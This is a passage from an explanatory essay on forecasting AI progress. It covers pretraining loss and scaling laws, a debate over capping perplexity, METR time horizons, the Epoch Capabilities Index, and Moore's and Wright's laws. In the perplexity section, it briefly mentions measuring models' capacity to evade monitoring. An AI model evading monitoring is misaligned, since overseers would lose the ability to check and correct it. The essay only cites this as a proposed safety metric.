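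The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the explanation is mundane: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. If so, the scaling law may have held throughout, even though the trend over calendar time broke. OpenAI's chart plots losses only by date. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would help to settle the question. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test data are few.

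### From loss to abilities

A claim that AI will surpass humans concerns what models can do, while the loss is an average over tokens. For example, a model might give the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 30% and one of the wrong answers 32%. If training raises the right answer to 33% and doesn't change the wrong one, the loss barely changes, but the model now gets the question right. If the wrong answer also rises, to 35%, the model still gets it wrong. So the score depends on the probabilities of particular wrong answers, which a scaling law for the loss doesn't predict.

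*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often models' task scores follow their loss in a regular way. It covered 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, including well-known tests of reading and common sense. For 18 tasks (39%), the scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the scores fell as the models improved, rose and fell again, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then suddenly jumped.

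The result also depended on details of the experiment. On a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured the loss on computer code instead of web text. Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed different patterns in the two studies. For example, scores on a test of common sense followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer choices.

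The figure of 39% depends on how one classifies the curves. A task on which models stay near chance and then improve abruptly counts as irregular. That is fair if the aim is to predict the performance of large models from small ones, since the small models' scores don't show that the improvement is coming. But someone who only wants to know whether ability rises with scale would count the same curve as a success. A curve can also look flat because a study tested too narrow a range of models. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one of the two studies found no trend because its models had similar losses, while the other covered a wider range and found one. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how many abilities will improve. It does refute the assumption that predictable loss implies predictable abilities, and it would still do so if the true share were 60%.

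Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), choosing metrics carefully removes some but not all of the irregularity. The paper also reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens. This regularity is useful, but its condition is hard to meet because developers keep changing their data.

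### The dispute over perplexity

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports figures that Pachocki published with his proposal, in which GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

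Pachocki matched the 0.76 to mathematics after the fact, so the match doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knows in advance what abilities a given perplexity will bring. The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 was made in advance, but it doesn't specify what the models will be able to do, so it would be hard to score.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges. It is hard to compare companies, the measure has little connection to tests that people can act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows its floor. The unknown floor matters a great deal for extrapolation. For OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.69 covers almost two thirds of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.65, but about 15% if it is 0.30.

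In his reply, Kaplan calls the loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He supports his objection about reinforcement learning with OpenAI's own models. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a composite scale of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

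Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening their models. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text, yet the model could be extremely capable. They think auditors would notice such a crude trick but might miss subtler ones. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would track the loss together with the abilities of finished models, their capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues share several of his objections but would still welcome a limit on perplexity, since others could add further measures later.

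Pachocki and Kaplan disagree mainly about how reliably the loss measures AI progress, and OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, except for the larger GPT-4.5, came from later stages of training.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. The loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching break in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks. To explain this, according to Techkoll's summary, three METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning before an answer, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. If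 they are right, predicting ability requires at least one more regularity besides the scaling law for pretraining. Lu notes that researchers haven't yet agreed on the mathematical form of a scaling law for reinforcement learning or for the compute a model uses while answering.

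## How AI capability is measured over time

People who extrapolate AI progress mostly rely on tests of finished models because nobody can yet work out a model's abilities from its loss. A single test is of little use for extrapolation because scores level off near 100%, even if models keep improving. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoid this ceiling by using scales with no upper limit, but people still have to keep adding harder tasks.

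### How METR builds a time horizon

METR ranks its tasks by how long they take people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and those in the suite it used until late 2026 ranged from one second to more than 20 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher usually estimates the length.

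A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Models pass most of the tasks that take people a few seconds and fewer of the longer ones. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ is the length of the task. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit each model's results. When a task's length equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other constant, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, so its S-shape has no bearing on whether progress over the years will level off.

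Solving the formula for the length at which a model succeeds with probability $p$ gives

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which for 80% is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6. Since $4^{1/0.6}$ is about 10, its 80% horizon is only one hour. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at 17 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. But the example shows how much a statement about the tasks AI "can do" depends on how many failures one accepts.

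A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR at the time put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes people, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people in the comparison are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would often need less time. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

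### The seven-month doubling and its revision

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) applied this method to models released since 2019 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In its announcement, METR (2025) offered the result as an explanation for why models beat experts on many benchmarks but were of limited help in people's daily work. The best models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but could reliably do only those that take a few minutes.

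In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the suite from 170 to 228. The number of tasks longer than eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The revision changed the doubling time as follows.

| Models included in the fit | Old tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
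| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row could hardly change because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. In the other rows, growth became faster because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes.

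Changing the tasks changes the measured rate of progress, even for the same models. The first version of GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. With the old tasks, their horizons were 5.4 and 138 minutes, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. With the new tasks, the same models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months.

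METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better. But a doubling time depends on both the models and the tasks used to measure it, and another reasonable set of tasks would have given a different number.

The choice of starting year changed the estimated doubling time more than the choice of tasks did. Even with the old suite, leaving out models from before 2024 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 109 days. Progress may have sped up, as Kwa and colleagues suspected. But the fit that starts in 2024 also uses the fewest models and covers the shortest period, so a few unusually strong releases can skew it.

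### How uncertain the horizons are

By early 2026, the best models failed few of the tasks used to measure their capability. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures on long tasks, the data barely constrain the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. The ends of the 95% interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

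In March 2026, a mistake in the fitting procedure prompted a METR researcher to examine how much the estimates depend on choices in the analysis. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Oddly, failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails a task that takes a person seconds. Under a steep logistic curve, such a failure is almost impossible for a strong model, so the best fit is a shallower curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. When the researcher replaced all failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Across the reasonable alternatives to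 the logistic curve, the 50% horizons of recent models dropped by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

A handful of tasks can change the estimate even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few public tasks in AI research on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Answers to public tasks can end up in training data, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. The researcher took the drop as a sign of how noisy the estimates are.

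The times humans take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. The researcher estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's estimates within a factor of four. The largest of many noisy estimates are likely to be too high, so METR has probably overestimated the length of its longest tasks and therefore the horizons of its best models. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons by around 30%, but the researcher couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

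Most of these alternatives fall within the published intervals, which are very wide. The researcher considered task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of how long they are. If METR had overestimated how long every task takes humans by the same factor, all horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would be unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, that would move the predicted date for reaching a given horizon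 by about five months.

This protection fails if the error grows with task length. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR and says it could change the doubling time.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that they are. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but elsewhere it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Yet the horizon grew faster after models had passed the 30-minute mark. METR's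 revised figures give a doubling about every 174 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, as the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes. If Fithian is right, the speed-up in 2025 was larger than METR's plot makes it look.

### Three dates for a one-month task

Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would be able to do a task that takes a person a month (167 working hours), if the trend continued and their results carried over to real software work. The revised slopes give much more specific dates.

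Take Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. A month of work is $167 \times 60 = 10{,}020$ minutes, so the number of doublings still needed was

$$\log_2 \frac{10{,}020}{320} \approx 4.97.$$

Multiplying by the three doubling times gives 974, 651 and 442 days. The last column below extends the same three lines only to mid-September 2026.

| Fitted to models since | Doubling time | Date of the one-month task | Horizon in September 2026 |
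| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | about 15 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | about 25 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | about 50 hours |

All three lines come from the same organisation, method and tasks, yet the first and last dates are 17 months apart. The starting value is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the middle slope, that range would move the date about four months later or five months earlier. Choosing another slope has a larger effect, and that choice depends on how far back one thinks the data are still relevant, which can't be determined from the plot.

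### The measurements of November 2026

For a while nobody could check these lines properly. In May 2026 METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November it published a new version. In the accompanying update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models were quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were becoming more difficult to measure.

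The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. It also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse than on coding. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both reports say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That matches the 131-day fit to models since 2023, but the original paper reported seven months.

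GPT-6 Astra, available in September 2026, had a measured time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. The three trend lines gave about 15, 25 and 50 hours for that month, so the measurement is closest to the fastest line, which is based on the least data. A one-month task is two more doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach it around April 2027. A forecast based on the full series because it was the longest would have been too low by a factor of more than two within ten months. Cotra guessed in January that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, and by March she had raised her guess to over 100 hours.

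Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. In the old suite, METR had timed people on most of the tasks, but on few of the long ones. If METR's researchers overestimate how long week-long projects take, the error falls mostly at the top of the scale, where the newest models are, and makes the trend line too steep. Timing professionals on such tasks would show whether the estimates are accurate, but each attempt takes a week of skilled work, and some attempts fail.

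Longer tasks also raise a problem that more timing can't solve. Cotra argues that few tasks are a year long in the way that finding one simple bug is an hour long. A large software project is more like a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks, just as a school test with a hundred questions is a hundred short tasks. If that were completely true, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size by dividing it up and giving the parts to copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software. In that case, the trend line would underestimate AI's ability to complete long projects. METR (2026) notes a related limit of its method, which is that all of its tasks were self-contained, while most work that takes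 people months requires collaboration. So it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the horizons greatly overstate AI's ability to do real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data released by OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. According to Faisal's summary, Naam's horizons for these tasks at 80% success are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The horizons he derives from METR's trend for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long.

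Part of this gap may arise because Naam got the METR figures by converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into horizons. The March analysis found that 80% horizons also depend on the choice of curve, but only by about a factor of two, and no plausible correction of that kind would remove a factor of 33. The gap more likely comes from differences between the tasks. METR selects tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result, and it expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam's comparison is evidence against reading "a working week" as a statement about office work in general, but it doesn't refute METR's measurements of its own tasks.

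Naam's potentially more important finding is that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. If that continued, both the level of AI capability and the speed of progress would depend on the kind of work. But four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a second trend, and METR's work on other domains had found similar exponential growth from different starting levels.

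### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) merges its benchmarks with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $\alpha$. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}},$$

and Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from a large table of results. A model doesn't need to have taken every test. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common, because the old tests are too easy for one and the new tests too hard for the other, but models from the years between took some of both and link them.

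This is almost the same formula as METR's, with $C$ in place of $\log h$ and $D$ in place of $\log t$. Capability on the ECI therefore corresponds to the logarithm of a time horizon, which is why the ECI can rise along a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially. METR bases difficulty on how long people take to do a task, whereas Epoch AI infers it from how well the models do.

The ECI scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI originally fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. On any one benchmark, each additional point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, $e^{\alpha}$. A model that scores 160 isn't 7% more capable than one that scores 150, just as 16 °C isn't 7% hotter than 15 °C.

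Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, Epoch AI had raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 169. That three-point change equals about eleven weeks of progress at the trend rate, so differences of a point or two between rival models mean little. Also in November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that the company's progress on the index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

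A single number can't show where a model is strong. Lee also calculated separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The scale also has no point that marks the level of a competent person, so Epoch AI had to test for that separately. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

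## Moore's law, Wright's law and the error of technology trends

METR's and Epoch AI's series cover only a few years, so nobody can check how well extrapolating them predicts ten years ahead. Price records for older technologies such as solar panels and memory chips run for decades, and researchers have used them to measure how far off extrapolations usually are. The error depends heavily on whether the series has a deterministic or a stochastic trend.

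### A fixed line and a random walk

Let $y(t)$ be the natural logarithm of a price or a score in year $t$, so that exponential growth or decline becomes a straight line. A series with a deterministic trend follows

$$y(t) = a + bt + e(t),$$

where $a$ is the starting level, $b$ is the yearly change and $e(t)$ is a random deviation that affects only year $t$. Someone who knew $a$ and $b$ exactly could therefore predict the value in fifty years as accurately as next year's.

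The simplest series with a stochastic trend is a random walk with drift:

$$y(t) = y(t-1) + b + e(t).$$

Each year now starts from wherever the last one ended. Applying the formula $h$ times gives

$$y(t+h) = y(t) + bh + e(t+1) + \dots + e(t+h),$$

so every shock stays in the sum for good. If the shocks are independent and each has standard deviation $K$, their sum has variance $hK^2$. The typical error therefore grows with the square root of $h$, even for someone who knows $b$ exactly.

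In practice nobody knows $b$. For a random walk, the natural estimate is the average yearly change over the past $m$ years, which has a variance of $K^2/m$. A mistake in the slope counts once for every year of the forecast, so it adds $h^2K^2/m$, and the total variance is

$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

Future shocks contribute most of this while $h$ is smaller than $m$. When $h$ is larger than $m$, the slope contributes most, and the error grows almost in proportion to $h$.

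The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by $m$. If METR's time horizons follow a random walk, the many models it has tested between the first and the latest help to average out measurement noise, but beyond that, only more years of data would improve our estimate of the slope.

Suppose a price record contains ten yearly changes in log price, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and we want to forecast the price ten years ahead. Under the random walk, the forecast variance is $0.15^2 \times (10 + 10)$, so the standard deviation is 0.67, or a factor of about 2. If the central forecast is \$100, the price has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between \$50 and \$200. If the log price instead scatters around a fixed line with a standard deviation of 0.15, the usual regression formula gives a forecast standard deviation of 0.27, or a factor of 1.3, and the range shrinks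 to between \$77 and \$130.

### Forecasting from past dates

To test which model better describes real technologies, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Most were chemicals, but others included transistors, hard disks, wind turbines, DNA sequencing, milk and Japanese beer. For every possible starting date in the past, they estimated the slope from the five preceding yearly changes, forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own scatter to pool steady technologies with volatile ones.

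The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to $h + h^2/m$, as for a random walk, but they were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that aren't independent, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. When they let part of each shock carry over into the next year, a carry-over of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons. But they chose that number to fit the errors, and their estimates from individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. Most of the records are too short to estimate the carry-over reliably for a single technology.

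The table applies the three versions to the example above, with ten yearly changes and a scatter of 0.15. Each entry is the factor that corresponds to one standard deviation.

| Years ahead | Fixed line | Random walk | Random walk with carry-over of 0.63 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The choice of forecasting model makes no difference one year ahead, so a few successful short-range predictions can't show that a trend is deterministic.

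I-beams of evidence like this have a weak spot in how the sample came about.

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their full records showed no clear improvement. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop, so real forecast errors would probably have been larger. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than about 11 years ahead.

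People usually ask when AI will reach some level, not what level it will reach by a given year. Dividing the error in the forecast level by the yearly change gives the error in years. With ten years of data, a ten-year forecast of transistor prices from the simple random walk has a standard error of about two years, because those prices fell by 0.50 a year in logarithms with a scatter of 0.24. The standard error for solar modules is nearly seven years, because their prices fell by only 0.10 a year with a scatter of 0.15.

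Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. Across the 53 technologies, a year's progress typically varied from the average by about three quarters of that average. If that ratio held for METR's time horizon, which grows faster than any of these technologies improved, a forecast date two years away, estimated from three years of data, would have a standard error of about 1.4 years.

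Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices. Starting from \$0.82 per watt in 2013, they expected prices to fall about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast works out to about \$0.27 in 2024. Modules sold for around \$0.10 that year, or less than \$0.08 after adjusting for inflation. That is far below the central forecast but within the 95% range, which by their formula extends down to about \$0.06.

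Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, use S-shaped growth curves to forecast how much electricity solar power will supply. Their 90% interval for 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. The forecast is still informative, because its median of 85 petawatt-hours is about equal to all the useful energy people consume in a year today. Wagenvoort and colleagues conclude that even the most aggressive official scenarios are too pessimistic about solar.

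### Progress with time or with production

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts use a generalised form of Moore's law, in which the cost $c$ of any technology falls exponentially with time:

$$c = c_0\, e^{-\mu t}.$$

Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, had proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost depends on $x$, the total number of units ever produced:

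$$c = c_1\, x^{-w}.$$

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage, whether the doubling takes one year or twenty. People usually explain this as learning by doing.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Moore's law, Wright's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

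Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws should be hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as $x = x_0 e^{gt}$, then its logarithm rises linearly with time, and substituting one for the other turns Moore's law into Wright's with $w = \mu/g$. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the log price of solar modules fell by 0.121 a year while log cumulative production grew by 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, the same as the value of $w$ estimated directly. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore came with a price cut of about 23%.

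That paper tested both laws again on 51 technologies. It gave Wright's law the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster has, and the forecasts were still only slightly better than those from Moore's law. Cumulative production smooths out booms and slumps, so it closely tracks the passage of time. The paper also cites researchers who found clearer differences between the laws. Alberth found Wright's law vastly superior in 2008. Results from Magee and colleagues in 2016 favor Moore's law, because costs fell exponentially even where experience, which they measured by patents, didn't grow exponentially.

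The two laws differ most in what they predict if production stops growing. Costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law, which is why Nagy and colleagues describe progress under it as "inexorable", but the decline would slow under Wright's law. A correlation between cost and production can't be used to tell which law is right, partly because falling costs may themselves increase production by raising sales.

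The Second World War provided something closer to an experiment, because the needs of the battlefield determined how many weapons the United States made. Production rose steeply and then fell, which helps separate the effect of experience from that of time. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses 152 monthly records of labour productivity and the overall cost declines of more than 500 military products. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, a typical case, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling. Across the data, experience and time each accounted for about half of the decline in costs.

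The effect of experience varied widely between products, and an earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant found that productivity stopped growing when production was scaled down. The average effect is still evidence against both the view that progress depends only on time and the view that it depends only on production experience. If AI behaved like wartime manufacturing, a collapse in investment would slow progress without stopping it. Anyone who extrapolates AI progress from time alone is implicitly assuming that such a collapse would make no difference.

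### The record of Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, first reported in the magazine *Electronics* in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, taking the number from about 60 to about 65,000.

In 1975 Moore revised his forecast by examining what had caused the past growth. He attributed it to larger chips, smaller components, and clever layouts that wasted less space. He argued that designers had almost no wasted space left to remove, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. Over ten years, that change reduces the growth from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

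For three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers halve both the dimensions of a transistor and its voltage, four times as many fit in the same area, each switches twice as fast, and each uses a quarter of the power, so the chip gets no hotter. This rule, known as Dennard scaling, explicitly requires the voltage to keep falling. Around 2005 the voltage could no longer keep falling, because transistors at very low voltages leak too much current when they are switched off.

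Clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes per second, then departed from their trend. Intel's 80286 ran at 6 megahertz in 1982 and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 in 2004, a doubling about every 2.4 years. Twenty more years at that rate would have brought processors to over 1,000 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2. Even with a generous yearly scatter of 0.3, the simple random walk gives a standard deviation of about a factor of 6 over those twenty years, but speeds fell short by a factor of about 200. So the error formula can fail badly when a physical condition stops holding. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge such breaks and argue only that, across many technologies, they are too rare and too small to make forecasting useless.

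Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years, which matches Moore's revised rate. But part of this growth came from making processors larger. Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon, each close to the largest that manufacturers can print, while the 4004 was tiny. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years between the 4004 and Nvidia's H100 of 2022.

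Transistor density has grown more slowly still in recent years. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips for AI, began mass-producing chips with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. It advertises that the process fits about 15% more transistors in the same area than the 3-nanometre version from two years earlier. In September 2022, Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared Moore's law dead and Intel's Pat Gelsinger declared it alive within days of each other. Both could point to evidence, because the law can be measured by density, cost or the size of the whole product.

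Lu argues that AI can no longer rely on transistors alone, and that more of its gains must now come from less precise arithmetic, better use of memory and better software. He regards Moore's law as an expectation around which the chip industry organised its investment, partly through shared roadmaps, and finds no single equivalent for AI. The computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in two years, halving every three months.

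### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to turn such trends into a law. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that the rate of growth itself increases. He expected roughly 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He described Moore's law as the fifth stage of a longer trend in computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and argued that a new technology takes over whenever the old one reaches its limits.

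Kurzweil has often pointed out that the price of computation kept falling smoothly through the Depression and two world wars. In statistical terms, he is claiming that the trend is deterministic, meaning that shocks have no lasting effect on it. But his chart covers more than fifteen orders of magnitude, so a factor of 2 takes up about 2% of its height. A war could have set computing back by years without the delay being visible on the chart.

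His claim that growth speeds up has better support. Farmer and Lafond cite two studies, from 2007 and 2011, in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods. To them, this suggests that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less.

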